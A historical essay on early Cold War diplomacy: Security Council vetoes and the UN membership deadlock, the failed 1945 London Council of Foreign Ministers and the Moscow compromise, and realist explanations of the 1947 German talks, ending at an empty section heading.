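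Eight days later the members considered a much smaller step, keeping Spain under observation without affecting the General Assembly's right to take up the question. The Council's president, a Mexican, thought this was procedural, but Gromyko disagreed. Eight members voted to call it procedural, and the Soviet Union and France voted against. Since both were permanent members, the president accepted that it was a question of substance. Gromyko then vetoed the text. This was the first double veto and France's first veto of any kind.

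The delay did Franco little good. In November the Security Council unanimously removed Spain from the list of matters before it, and in December the General Assembly recommended that members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid. The Assembly could take up any subject that the Council dropped, and it has no veto, though it can only recommend.

### A count for 1946 and 1947

The Soviet Union cast twenty-two vetoes in the two years and France cast two. The table gives them by subject. Counts of the early votes vary slightly. Paul Hasluck, Australia's representative, put the Soviet total for 1946 at ten. The difference probably comes from the four Spanish votes, some of which were on the classification or on part of a text.

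| Subject | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for membership | 3 Soviet | 7 Soviet |
| Greece's northern border | 1 Soviet | 5 Soviet |
| Spain | 4 Soviet, 1 French | none |
| Syria and Lebanon | 1 Soviet | none |
| Corfu Channel | none | 1 Soviet |
| Indonesia | none | 1 French |
| Total | 9 Soviet, 1 French | 13 Soviet, 1 French |

Greece accused Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia of helping communist guerrillas across its northern border. In September 1946 the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal to send a commission there, but it agreed to one that December. When most of the commission's members upheld the Greek complaint, the Soviet Union cast five vetoes against proposals to follow up their report. The General Assembly sent its own observers in October 1947.

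The Corfu Channel case began when mines damaged two British destroyers off Albania and killed forty-four men. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that in effect blamed Albania. Two weeks later it abstained when the Security Council advised Britain and Albania to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which held Albania responsible in 1949. France vetoed a Soviet proposal for a commission to supervise a ceasefire in Indonesia, where the Netherlands was fighting to recover its colony.

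These vetoes stopped inquiries, findings, border commissions and the admission of new members, the areas where Evatt had predicted trouble. None of them prevented the Security Council from using force. At Harvard on 17 October 1947, Evatt called the veto power dangerous (The Harvard Crimson, *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous*, 1947), and that description fits the Greek case best. The Soviet Union was not formally a party to that dispute, so the rule requiring parties to abstain did not apply to it, and it could shield three friendly governments from an inquiry.

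But "paralysis" is too strong a word for the two years as a whole. The Security Council adopted thirty-seven resolutions in that time, including a call for a ceasefire in Indonesia, and some vetoes only sent a question elsewhere. The critics correctly predicted where the veto would be used but exaggerated how much business it would stop.

They made no progress on changing the rule. In the General Assembly in late 1946, Cuba proposed a conference to revise the Charter, and Australia proposed a milder appeal to the permanent members not to use the veto on questions of peaceful settlement. According to the Australian delegation, China objected that even the Australian text amounted to revision and would do nothing about the great powers' lack of unity, and Gromyko categorically opposed any amendment of the Charter. The delegation also reported that Britain and the United States supported its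 text in committee, while the Soviet group voted against it, joined by France or China on different paragraphs. In December the Assembly asked the five permanent members to see that their voting privilege did not hold up decisions.

### The membership deadlock

Almost half of the Soviet vetoes in those two years kept countries out of the United Nations. A new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. According to the Security Council's record, reprinted by the United Nations, the Council decided in May 1946 to consider all applications together in August, after a committee had examined them.

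In August, eight countries were seeking membership. The United States proposed admitting all of them at once, but Gromyko refused, insisting that the Security Council judge each on its merits. The Council approved Afghanistan, Iceland and Sweden. The Soviet Union vetoed Ireland, Portugal and Transjordan, mainly because it had no diplomatic relations with them, though the Charter requires only that a state be peace-loving and able and willing to carry out its obligations. Albania received five votes and Mongolia six, short of the seven required, so no Western power needed to veto them.

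A year later the two sides had swapped positions. The peace treaties of 1947 had opened the way for the five defeated minor Axis states to apply. Moscow offered to support Italy and Finland if the other Council members accepted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania as well, and when they refused, it vetoed Italy and Finland. The Western governments held that the three communist applicants were breaking the human-rights clauses of their treaties, and now insisted on judging each case separately. In May 1948 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to six, that a member could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others, but the Soviet Union ignored the advice.

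Each side could keep out the other's candidates for membership, the West by withholding votes and the Soviet Union by vetoing. Neither gained anything by giving way alone. The United Nations admitted a few countries that neither bloc opposed, the last of them Indonesia in September 1950, and then admitted no new members for more than five years.

Canada led the effort that broke the deadlock over new members. In December 1955 the General Assembly asked the Security Council, by 52 votes to 2, to consider eighteen applicants, five communist and thirteen non-communist. On 13 December Nationalist China, which regarded Mongolia as Chinese territory, vetoed Mongolia's application. The Soviet Union responded the same day with fifteen vetoes, against the thirteen non-communist applicants and against South Korea and South Vietnam, which China had added. The next morning the Soviet delegate proposed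 going ahead without Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved the remaining sixteen in one resolution on 14 December, by eight votes to none, with the United States, China and Belgium abstaining.

The sixteen were Albania, Austria, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Ceylon, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Jordan, Laos, Libya, Nepal, Portugal, Romania and Spain. The Soviet Union therefore voted to admit Franco's government, with which it had demanded a complete break nine years earlier. The package was plainly the kind of linkage that the court had advised against. It worked because one text listed all sixteen, so either side could still defeat the whole package if the other broke the bargain. Japan had to wait another year, and Mongolia until 1961.

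### What the defenders answered

The veto's defenders reply that the number of vetoes is a better measure of who was in the minority than of who was obstructive. The Council had eleven votes, and in 1946 the Soviet Union could count on only its own and Poland's. To defeat a proposal without a veto, it needed three more members to withhold their votes, and it could rarely find them. The United States could usually find five easily, as it had against Albania and Mongolia. When a government loses most votes, every refusal it makes is recorded as a veto, while a government that usually wins can refuse just as firmly by leaving a proposal one vote short.

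Later history supports this. From 1946 to 1969 the Soviet Union cast 93 per cent of all vetoes and the United States cast none. Then decolonisation brought in dozens of new members, many critical of Washington, and the Western majority disappeared. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970, together with Britain, over white-ruled Southern Rhodesia. The Soviet ambassador said that the Americans had used an "automatic majority" to impose their will and that times had changed. Between 1970 and 1991 the United States cast 56 per cent of the vetoes.

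American opinion on the veto had also changed with the voting. In June 1948 the Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Vandenberg, who had defended the veto three years before. It asked the permanent members to agree voluntarily not to use the veto on peaceful settlement or the admission of members. Evatt had asked for something close to this, and the American delegation had voted it down. A month later *The Problem of Voting in the Security Council* (1948), a report by a committee of the General Assembly, considered which decisions should need only seven votes. The Assembly recommended a list of such decisions in April 1949, over Soviet opposition. A defender of the veto could fairly say that Washington had accepted the principle only when it no longer had to give anything up.

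This reply is convincing about who used the veto and why, but it does not answer Evatt's objection. He had argued that a country outside a dispute should not be able to stop the Security Council from mediating, and that holds whether the country is the United States with a majority behind it or the Soviet Union without one. The reply does weaken a common version of the critics' argument, that Soviet obstinacy wrecked a body that would otherwise have worked. Without the veto, the Western powers would have won the Greek and Corfu votes and seated their own candidates, and the Soviet Union would have had to decide whether such a body was worth belonging to.

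### The record since

By 7 April 2026 the five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, blocking 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a running tally on a website devoted to Security Council procedure. Sixty of the vetoes were on UN membership, and the Soviet Union cast fifty-one of those.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Since 1990 | Latest |
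|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 | Between September 2025 and April 2026 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | September 2025 |
| Britain | 30 | none | 1989 |
| China | 22 | 19 | Between September 2025 and April 2026 |
| France | 18 | none | 1989 |

Russia and China apparently cast their latest vetoes against the same proposal, since the September 2025 edition of the tally has one fewer veto for each of them and one fewer blocked proposal. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the United Nations' own list, records American vetoes on the Middle East on 4 June and 18 September 2025. The second blocked a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. Totals differ by a few votes between lists, partly because some count vetoes of single paragraphs and amendments. Some lists give Britain thirty-two, for example.

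The Charter's rule on amendments has worked as Evatt feared, and no amendment has narrowed the veto. The General Assembly has instead tried to make vetoes more embarrassing. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly adopted without a vote a proposal led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, and the permanent member that cast it may speak first. The Assembly held the first such debate that June, after Russia and China had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. These debates cannot reverse a veto, and Russia, China and the United States have all cast more vetoes since.

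## The view that diplomacy broke the Council of Foreign Ministers

The Council of Foreign Ministers had no written voting rule to blame for its deadlock. Its first session, at Lancaster House in London, broke down on 2 October 1945 after ten days of argument over which ministers could attend the treaty discussions. Many people at the time, and some historians since, saw this as a failure of diplomatic skill. On their account, the Allies had built a workable body and had several treaties within reach, but the talks failed because a few tired and suspicious men misread one another.

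The men were an odd match. Byrnes, a former senator from South Carolina known for brokering deals, had been secretary of state since July. Ernest Bevin, who replaced Eden the same month, had spent most of his career running a trade union. Molotov had been foreign minister since 1939 and could settle nothing without Stalin's approval. Time reported that Byrnes and Molotov did not get along, that Molotov disliked Bevin, and that meetings went better when the French or Chinese minister chaired them.

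If bad handling broke the session, there should be evidence that both sides would have accepted a deal in September, and the two sides should have reached one later without either changing what it wanted. Records from both sides make it possible to check this. The Russian historian Vladimir Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*, published the cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged during the session, often more than once a day. The cables are much franker than anything either man told the allies.

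### Ten days of ordinary bargaining

At the opening meeting on 11 September, Bevin suggested that all five ministers join every discussion, but that only the powers entitled by the Potsdam formula to draft a treaty take decisions on it. He thought it would be awkward to shut members out of some meetings or ask them to leave halfway through. Byrnes agreed. According to the statement Bevin (1945) made to the House of Commons a week after the breakdown, Molotov repeated the proposal in his own words before accepting it, so he can hardly have misunderstood it.

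The ministers then held sixteen meetings in ten days. By Bevin's account they practically agreed on a treaty with Finland and sent the question of Italy's colonies to their deputies. They asked the deputies to find a border between Italy and Yugoslavia that would leave as few people as possible under foreign rule. They also began work on the treaties with Romania and Bulgaria, using the Soviet drafts.

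Molotov was fairly cheerful in *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1945), which he sent to Stalin on 19 September. He reported that the ministers had taken no final decisions, and that this was normal because disagreements usually take up the first half or even three-quarters of such conferences. He had withheld his consent to parts of the Italian treaty, partly to find out first what the others would accept for Germany's former allies in the east. He wrote that the other four delegations had acted as if they could settle matters without the Soviet Union, which they could not, and he expected hard bargaining and a search for compromises.

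Stalin cared less about compromise. On 12 September he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania, whose prime minister, Petru Groza, had just visited Moscow. If the Americans and British would not accept the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, Molotov should warn them that the Soviet Union would find it hard to agree to a treaty with Italy. The next day Stalin reasoned that if they signed with Italy by themselves, they would set a precedent for the Soviet Union to sign with its own satellites. If the session ended with nothing decided, he wrote, "we should not be afraid of such an outcome either".

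Bargaining theorists call this kind of fallback an outside option, meaning what a member can get by acting alone or with a smaller group if the joint body decides nothing. Stalin had a good outside option in Romania and Bulgaria because his army was already there, so another year without treaties would do him little harm in either country. Byrnes had no comparable way to get what he wanted there.

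Still, Stalin does not seem to have gone into the session seeking a break with the United States and Britain. That same week he decided that Marshal Georgy Zhukov should accept an invitation to the United States, because Truman might take a refusal badly. He also let Molotov tell the British that a Soviet football team and an opera and ballet company could visit.

He also wanted the Soviet Union to run Tripolitania, the western part of Italian Libya, as a trustee, and to keep a few warships in its ports. Molotov relied on a letter Stettinius had written at San Francisco, promising American support for a Soviet trusteeship somewhere. Byrnes first claimed not to know of the letter and then found nothing specific in it. He told the ministers that he could consider Britain eligible to be a trustee without having to support a British claim to the moon and the sun.

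That exchange came on the morning of 21 September, at the end of a long dispute about Romania. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1945) record it at length. The Americans had attached a note to their draft terms saying that they would discuss a treaty but would not conclude one until Romania had a broadly representative government. Molotov asked why the United States kept up relations with Franco's Spain and with Argentina, and suggested that it disliked Groza's government for being friendly to Moscow. Byrnes replied that Washington had recognised Finland's government, which was also friendly to Moscow, and that Vyshinsky had given the Romanian king two and a half hours to install Groza. Molotov called this hearsay and predicted that the famous two hours would soon become two minutes. Byrnes eventually said that they did not and could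 not agree about Romania.

The meeting had begun with a tedious argument about whether to circulate minutes. Bevin ended it by dropping his proposal and solemnly promising Byrnes not to discuss procedure again for the rest of the conference. The next morning Molotov raised a procedural dispute that made the promise impossible to keep.

### The reversal of 22 September

Stalin had noticed a remark in Molotov's reports that the French and Chinese were following the Americans, and he asked, through Vyshinsky, why they were discussing the Finnish and Balkan treaties at all. Molotov answered that he had not thought the point significant and that Bevin and Byrnes had insisted on it. On 21 September Stalin sent him a reprimand, using the formal Russian word for "you" instead of the familiar one, and told him to go back to the Potsdam decision. Stalin wrote that neither the United States nor Britain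 had talked about majorities and minorities while they alone opposed the Soviet Union, and that Molotov had given Byrnes the chance to do so by letting in the French and Chinese.

Molotov admitted "a grave oversight" and promised to end the joint sessions, though he warned that this would be a sharp turn. On the morning of 22 September he told Byrnes and Bevin that they had all been violating the Potsdam agreement and that he could not go on discussing the treaties under the rule of 11 September. He later let them know that he was acting on instructions, and Stalin held the admission against him. The five ministers met again at 5.30 that afternoon with Molotov in the chair. The U.S. State Department's *Record of Decisions of the Seventeenth Meeting* (1945) shows that they put off the treaties and continued with the rest of the agenda. They noted, for example, that Britain and the Soviet Union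 both still promised to leave Iran, an issue that came before the Security Council in 1946.

Byrnes and Bevin appealed over Molotov's head to Stalin. In a short, polite exchange of messages (Stalin 1945), Truman asked Stalin to tell Molotov not to let the session break up. Stalin replied that he had asked Molotov about the matter and was waiting for an answer, although he had ordered the reversal himself two days before. In a second message, Truman conceded that, on a strict reading of the Potsdam text, France and China had no right to take part unless the others invited them. But he remembered an understanding at Potsdam that they could attend without voting, and he proposed treating the decision of 11 September as the invitation. He wrote that the issue was "too small a matter" to disrupt the work. Stalin denied that there had been any such understanding.

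Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, did no better. Attlee (1945) passed on Stalin's reply in *The British Prime Minister (Attlee) to President Truman*. Stalin argued that the Potsdam decisions would lose their value if the foreign ministers could waive one part of them.

Molotov's legal case was respectable. When he claimed on 26 September that Byrnes agreed with his reading of the text, Byrnes confirmed it, adding only that there had been a different understanding in the discussions at Potsdam. Bevin relied on a clause that let the ministers adapt their procedure to the problem at hand, and pointed out that Molotov's reading would require them to send the French and Chinese ministers out of the room for the Balkan treaties, and Byrnes as well for the Finnish one. But Eden had raised the same complication at Potsdam, and the three governments had accepted the formula anyway.

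It is harder to see why Stalin cared so much. France and China had no vote on the treaties concerned, and the ministers could decide nothing without the Soviet Union, as Molotov had just reminded him. In June he had readily given up a veto on discussion in the Security Council. Pechatnov argues that Stalin liked working with two partners he could play off against each other and did not want to face four potential opponents. After Potsdam the Soviet foreign ministry had told its diplomats that the formula was satisfactory because it kept the number of partners to a "sufficient minimum". On the evening of the reprimand, before it reached him, Molotov himself complained to Georges Bidault, the French minister, that the others usually lined up against him.

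Byrnes told the other Western ministers that Molotov was using the argument over procedure as an excuse to break up the conference because he could not get his own way. Many historians have agreed, and Molotov described the issue to Bevin as trivial. When Seymour Cocks, a Labour member, asked in the Commons whether the procedural question had come up the day after the deadlock on Romania, Bevin said it had come up the day after an "exchange of views" and denied that there had been a deadlock.

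Pechatnov found no sign of such a scheme in the instructions to Molotov, where Stalin treats the procedure as important in itself, though he allows that Stalin might have hidden his purpose even from Molotov. The cables fit a mixed motive better than a pure pretext. Stalin seems to have been truly angry about the French and Chinese, but he was also failing to get his way on Romania and had written a week earlier that he could accept a failed session. He therefore had little reason to overlook the irritation to keep the talks going.

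### Offers that came close

During the last week the ministers repeatedly came close to a settlement. On 26 September Molotov proposed reversing the decision of 11 September. Bevin asked why he should accept Stalin's interpretation and abandon his own prime minister. According to Bohlen's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945), Bevin then wondered whether Molotov would accept a statement that, despite the 11 September decision, the ministers would from then on handle the treaties as agreed at Potsdam. Molotov thought this was very close to his own proposal, but Bevin had made clear that he could not speak for his government, and the idea went no further.

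The next day, Byrnes offered to accept the narrow drafting groups that Molotov wanted if the ministers also agreed to call a peace conference where France, China and other wartime allies could give their views. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945) records that neither Bevin nor Molotov was keen. Bevin did not want to narrow the procedure until the heads of government had agreed that it would be broadened later. Molotov questioned what interest Haiti and Nicaragua had in these treaties, and said that he would have to consult Moscow.

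Stalin answered on 27 September with the cable from which Pechatnov took the title of his paper. He wrote that the allies were pressing on Molotov to break his will, and that Molotov should show complete "adamancy" even if the Americans offered concessions in the hope of getting larger ones. The session might come to nothing, he added, but that would be a failure for Byrnes, and "we must not grieve over that".

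Molotov agreed by cable the next day that failure was better than large concessions, but he also described a deal he would accept. He wanted the Americans to establish relations with Romania and Bulgaria soon and to promise a date for an allied control council in Japan, where General Douglas MacArthur was running the occupation on American authority. He thought Moscow should come to terms if the Americans gave way on even one of these points.

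Japan mattered to Stalin about as much as the Balkans did. He had called the American and British refusal to discuss it "the height of impudence", and he told Molotov to hint that the Americans were hiding Japanese gold. Molotov mentioned a rumour of one or two billion dollars' worth. Byrnes asked whether he really thought that Americans had put the gold in a sack and shipped it home, and Molotov replied that he had said nothing about a sack.

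Byrnes also faced opposition in his own delegation. John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer who had advised the party's presidential candidate in 1944, was in London as an adviser because the treaties would need Republican votes in the Senate. *The threat of peace* (Ward, 1979), a study of Byrnes and the Council, is the usual source for their dispute. Pechatnov, citing Ward, writes that Byrnes was at one point ready to compromise but could not overcome Dulles's resistance. Other accounts add that Dulles threatened to go home and publicly attack the bargain as appeasement. After the conference, when nearly everyone called it a failure, Time reported that Dulles strongly disagreed.

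The ministers also lost their tempers. Near the end Molotov argued that if any member backed out of a decision, it became void. Bevin replied that this was very close to Hitler's method. Molotov started to leave, and Bevin had to withdraw the remark. The comparison was foolish, but Bevin was right to object. A unanimity rule gives each member a veto over new decisions, and Molotov was claiming one over old decisions as well. Under his rule the ministers could not have relied on anything they had agreed.

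By this time the other ministers had agreed to Molotov's request for four separate records of their work, to be signed by five, four, three and two ministers, depending on which governments had a right to take part in each treaty. He then refused to sign any of them until the others struck out the decision of 11 September. They offered to add a sentence recording that the Soviet government regarded the decision as a breach of the Potsdam agreement, but this did not satisfy him.

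On 1 October Sir Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador in Moscow, brought Molotov eight points from Bevin. Britain would send a new envoy to Romania and Bulgaria and would recognise both governments if the envoy reported favourably. The ministers would change the decision of 11 September. In return, France would get a full vote on the peace treaties. On 2 October Molotov told Stalin that the offer was a set of tricks for keeping the French in. Molotov believed that Byrnes and Bevin planned to wreck the session that day and blame him.

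So each side went into the final meeting thinking the other had arranged the failure. Molotov was probably wrong about Bevin, who had brought him a real offer the day before. Byrnes was wrong about Molotov, who still hoped for a deal, but the same suspicion of Stalin would have been nearly right. Stalin told Molotov to take it easy, writing, "We will lose nothing, only they will."

The ministers parted without a communiqué. Their secretaries compiled a list of decisions, which the U.S. State Department later published, and it gives alternative versions where the delegations could not agree on what had happened. Stalin then discovered that American and British leaders knew the course of the session better than Soviet leaders did, because the Soviet delegation had brought home no stenographic record. He gave his staff five days to write one.

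### Three ministers in Moscow

The American embassy in Moscow advised Washington to let the Russians "stew" until they made the first move, but Truman wrote to Stalin instead. Averell Harriman, the ambassador, delivered the letter at Stalin's holiday house on the Black Sea on 24 October. The letter repeated Byrnes's offer of narrower drafting in exchange for a peace conference. Stalin had hoped for something on Japan, but Harriman had brought nothing on it. About a month later Byrnes proposed that the three foreign ministers meet in Moscow, without France and China. Bevin deeply resented that Byrnes had not asked the British first.

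Stalin was less willing to compromise than Molotov, the opposite of what Byrnes had hoped. That autumn Stalin was punishing Molotov for being soft. In November he rebuked Molotov for tentatively accepting an American plan that let a majority including the United States make decisions about Japan, because Stalin wanted decisions to be unanimous.

In early December, after foreign newspapers reported that Molotov had relaxed Soviet censorship, Stalin cabled three of his other lieutenants that such a man could not remain his first deputy. They summoned Molotov and read him the message, and reported that he "shed some tears". They also reminded him of his mistakes in London, where he had mentioned his instructions and so given foreigners the impression that he favoured concessions and Stalin did not.

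Stalin took Molotov back into favour on 9 December with a cable on the lessons of the autumn. He wrote that the Americans and British had retreated by leaving out France and China, and that the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious with such partners if it gave in to intimidation. Byrnes left for Moscow a few days later, expecting to do better by talking to Stalin directly.

The Romanian historian Alin-Victor Matei follows the talks on Romania and Bulgaria almost hour by hour in *Secretary of State Byrnes, the US East European policy and the Moscow Conference*. Byrnes had sent the newspaper publisher Mark Ethridge to look at both countries, and Ethridge had written a highly critical report. Byrnes did not publish it, and he had not told Truman what was in it when he gave Molotov a partial translation on 18 December. Matei notes that the Soviet side then knew more about the report than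 Truman or Bevin did.

Two days later Byrnes asked for reorganised governments and early elections in both countries. Molotov called the proposals unacceptable, but on 22 December he suggested that Romania's government might take in one or two people without party ties. The next day Byrnes saw Stalin, who joked that he could send the writer Ilya Ehrenburg to Romania to write another impartial report.

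Stalin then agreed that the Romanian government could add members of two opposition parties, provided that they were "loyal" and that three leading opposition politicians stayed out. Representatives of the three powers would go to Bucharest to arrange it. In Bulgaria, where a government list had just won a rigged election, the Soviet Union would give the government friendly advice to do the same. The two men settled the method in a few minutes. Their ministers and drafters then needed several days to agree on the wording, and Molotov, Byrnes and Bevin spent Christmas Day arguing about the meaning of "loyal" and whether to put "truly" in front of "representative".

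The table compares the final bargain with what each side had wanted in London.

| Question | Soviet position in London | Western position in London | Agreement in Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the treaties | Only the powers named in the Potsdam formula | All five ministers discuss; the named powers decide | Only the named powers |
| Peace conference | No answer without consulting Moscow | A conference of states that had fought in the war | A conference that could recommend changes |
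| Romania | Recognise Groza's government | No American treaty without a representative government | Two opposition politicians join; recognition follows |
| Bulgaria | Recognise the government | No American treaty without a representative government | The Soviet Union advises the government to add two opposition members; recognition follows |
| Japan | An allied control council with power over MacArthur | The Americans refuse to discuss it | An advisory council in Tokyo and a commission in Washington |

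The Soviet Union gave up very little in the Balkans and got only the appearance of power in Japan. MacArthur had to consult the council in Tokyo but did not have to obey it. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China each had a veto in the commission, but Washington could issue interim orders while the members argued. Byrnes got his peace conference and Soviet consent to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

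Truman complained that Byrnes had compromised too much and had barely kept him informed. He later claimed to have told Byrnes that he was tired of "babying the Soviets", though Byrnes denied hearing it. George Kennan, then a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, thought that Byrnes had wanted an agreement for its effect at home and had sacrificed the interests of countries he knew nothing about to get it. Pechatnov remarks that Truman's treatment of Byrnes closely resembled Stalin's treatment of Molotov, since both leaders accused their negotiators of weakness and of acting on their own.

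### How much the handling mattered

The best evidence for blaming diplomacy is how quickly the ministers repaired the breakdown. On 27 September Byrnes proposed narrow drafting groups and a peace conference, the procedure that the ministers adopted in December. The next day Molotov outlined a deal, with movement on the Balkans or Japan in exchange for agreement on the rest, that was close to the political bargain they reached in December. No war or change of government came in between. If Byrnes and Stalin had been willing to accept in September what they accepted in December, they could have avoided a three-month delay and a public quarrel.

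But Byrnes, or at least his delegation, was not willing in September. He told the ministers on 21 September that the United States could not conclude a treaty with the existing Romanian government, but by Christmas he had settled for two extra ministers in it. Matei dates his retreat to the last days of the London session and calls the Soviet concessions in Moscow insignificant. The talks reopened, then, because the United States lowered its demands. Dulles understood the terms when he blocked a compromise, and he thought they conceded too much. A friendlier Bevin or a more patient Byrnes would not have changed his mind or Stalin's. Stalin had decided by 13 September that he could do without an agreement, more than a week before the argument about procedure began.

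The later history of that argument supports the same conclusion. In April 1946, when the ministers met in Paris, the Soviet Union let France join the discussion of the Balkan treaties. Molotov had halted the London session to prevent this. By the Paris meeting he had the Western concessions on Romania and Bulgaria, and according to Pechatnov he hoped that the French would divide the allies. Bevin had changed his position too. In October 1945 he told the Commons that the quarrel involved a big question of principle about how far the three great powers could exclude other nations from matters that gravely concerned them. In December 1945 he flew to Moscow for a meeting that excluded France and China.

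Diplomacy does explain much about the form and timing of the breakdown. If Molotov had objected on 11 September, the ministers would have argued about France and China's role before either had attended sixteen meetings, and nobody would have had to humiliate them by asking them to leave. Byrnes believed that Molotov was the obstacle, so he sought a remedy from Stalin, who was giving Molotov his orders. It also took some skill to find wording that let the United States recognise Groza's government without appearing to surrender.

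The wording could not achieve more than that. The Romanian government took in the two opposition ministers in January 1946, and Britain and the United States recognised it in February. That November, Groza's side won an election by fraud. In Bulgaria, the opposition refused to join the government on the terms offered, and the United States withheld recognition until October 1947, a week after the government hanged the opposition's leader, Nikola Petkov.

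## The view that the powers wanted incompatible things

Byrnes could accept a poor bargain over Romania, but no one could accept one over Germany. It had more than sixty million people and the coal and steel of the Ruhr, and four armies each occupied part of it. Realist scholars think that states put their own security first because no government above them protects them. They doubt that any voting rule or set of ministers could have produced a German treaty in 1947, because the Soviet Union and the Western powers wanted incompatible things.

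### How victory breaks an alliance

The bluntest version of this argument is *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. He held that institutions are basically "a reflection of the distribution of power in the world" and have little independent effect on what states do. He assumed that states have no authority above them, that every state can do the others some harm, that none can be sure what the others intend, that each wants above all to survive, and that each thinks strategically about how to do so. He concluded that states fear one another, rely on themselves and watch how their power changes relative to their rivals'. A government may therefore refuse a deal that would benefit it because the other side would gain more, and it also has to worry that the other side will cheat.

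A common enemy pushes these worries aside. In 1943 Washington welcomed Soviet victories over the German army, and it mattered little which ally gained more from the alliance as long as Germany lost. Once Germany had surrendered, each ally had to reconsider who could threaten it. For the United States and the Soviet Union, the only serious potential threat was the other.

The realist Kenneth Waltz explained in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) why the change was so quick. He argued that allies usually share a fear and diverge when they have to decide what they want. A state may be unsure which rival to worry about when there are several great powers, but when there are only two, "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt". Britain was no longer a third great power, and in February 1947 it told Washington that it could not afford to go on supporting Greece and Turkey. Waltz expected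 the two rivals to be careful and did not think they were bound to fight. His theory suggests that allied bodies would keep meeting but settle nothing important.

After any alliance breaks up, it is easy to say that its members wanted incompatible things. The records of 1947 allow a stricter test of this explanation, because they show what each power asked for and what it turned down.

### Moscow, March and April 1947

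The ministers began their session on Germany in Moscow on 10 March and held 43 meetings in just over six weeks. George Marshall, the wartime head of the American army, had replaced Byrnes in January. The table gives the ministers' positions, which hardly changed before the end of the year.

| Power | Reparations | Economic unity | German government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 10 billion dollars by 1965, including goods from current production | Open the zone boundaries after central German agencies exist and the ministers have settled how Germany will pay; four-power control of the Ruhr | A central government on the model of the Weimar Republic, with a weaker president |
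| United States | Factories and equipment only, while Germany depends on American aid | Open the boundaries at once | A provisional government of state representatives, leading to a federation |
| Britain | Nothing from current production until Germany pays its way and repays the cost of its imports | A joint import and export plan, pooled resources and open boundaries | A central government with limited powers |
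| France | Coal, and no priority for Germany's recovery over that of its victims | A special regime for the Ruhr; the Saar joined economically to France | A provisional government of state representatives |

Reparations divided the powers most. At Yalta the Soviet and American delegations had accepted a total of 20 billion dollars, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for discussion, while the British had refused to name a figure. At Potsdam the powers agreed that each would take reparations mainly from its own occupation zone. Molotov treated the Yalta figure as still valid, but Marshall and Bevin thought the Potsdam agreement had replaced it. Soviet losses in the war gave Molotov a strong moral claim. But the western zones could not feed themselves, so the United States and Britain would have had to pay for the imports that kept German factories running while their products went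 east.

The four powers disagreed less about the form of a German government. Molotov wanted political parties, trade unions and anti-fascist organisations to help set up the provisional government, as the Northern Advocate's *Germany's Government* (1947) reported, while the three Western ministers wanted delegates from the German states. The choice affected who would run the country, because the Communists were stronger in the unions and organisations of the Soviet zone than in the elected state governments of the west.

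The gap looked narrower still when Bevin met Stalin on 24 March. In the Soviet minutes, LSE's *Record of a conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and E. Bevin* (1947), Stalin proposes reviving the Weimar constitution without the article that had given the president almost absolute power. The states would have their own parliaments, and there would be no army or navy ministry. Bevin saw no great difference between this and his own plan, and both men thought agreement possible. Bevin also said that if the ministers agreed on economic unity, Britain would put production in the Ruhr, which lay in its zone, under a central administration controlled by the Allies, on the same terms as industry in every other zone. Stalin called this a new approach that needed thought. Bevin said he had no objection to Germany paying reparations, as long as Britain did not end up paying for them.

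Marshall offered something that every victor claimed to want. On 14 April he asked the ministers to appoint negotiators at once for a four-power treaty to keep Germany disarmed for forty years, as Papers Past's *Keeping Germany Disarmed* reported. The treaty, which Byrnes had first proposed, would have committed the United States to Europe for far longer than anyone had expected at Tehran. The Soviet counter-draft, reported in Papers Past's *Preventing German Rearmament*, added four-power control of the Ruhr and state ownership of German trusts and banks. Stalin had told Bevin that he accepted the treaty in principle but wanted reparations in it. So Moscow would not accept a guarantee against Germany without these additions, although Germany had invaded the country six years earlier. A government that still feared Germany more than it feared its allies would have had good reason to accept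 the guarantee and keep arguing about the rest.

Marshall saw Stalin on the evening of 15 April and complained about Soviet delays and suspicion. Stalin defended the claim to ten billion dollars in reparations and wanted a German government above those of the states. He was not worried by the lack of progress, which he compared to the first skirmishes of reconnaissance forces, and said that people usually compromised once they had worn themselves out arguing. In a broadcast after his return, Marshall quoted Stalin as saying that "compromises were possible on all the main questions", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Marshall Sees Danger to Europe In Conference Failure*.

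This patience alarmed Marshall. Bohlen, who was there, wrote in his memoirs that Marshall came away believing Stalin saw drift as the best way to advance Soviet interests. Marshall told his listeners that "the patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate" and said he would not wait for "compromise through exhaustion", according to the text printed in the Evening Star's *Mr Marshall Believes Moscow Conference May Yet Produce Results* (1947).

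Not everyone thought the failure was final. Edward Mason, a Harvard economist who had advised Marshall in Moscow, considered two readings in *Reflections on the Moscow Conference*. One was that it was too early to give up on Germany after one session, since the five earlier treaties had also taken many meetings. The other was that the powers had no common interest there to build on. They had another chance to agree when they met in London seven months later.

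### London, November and December 1947

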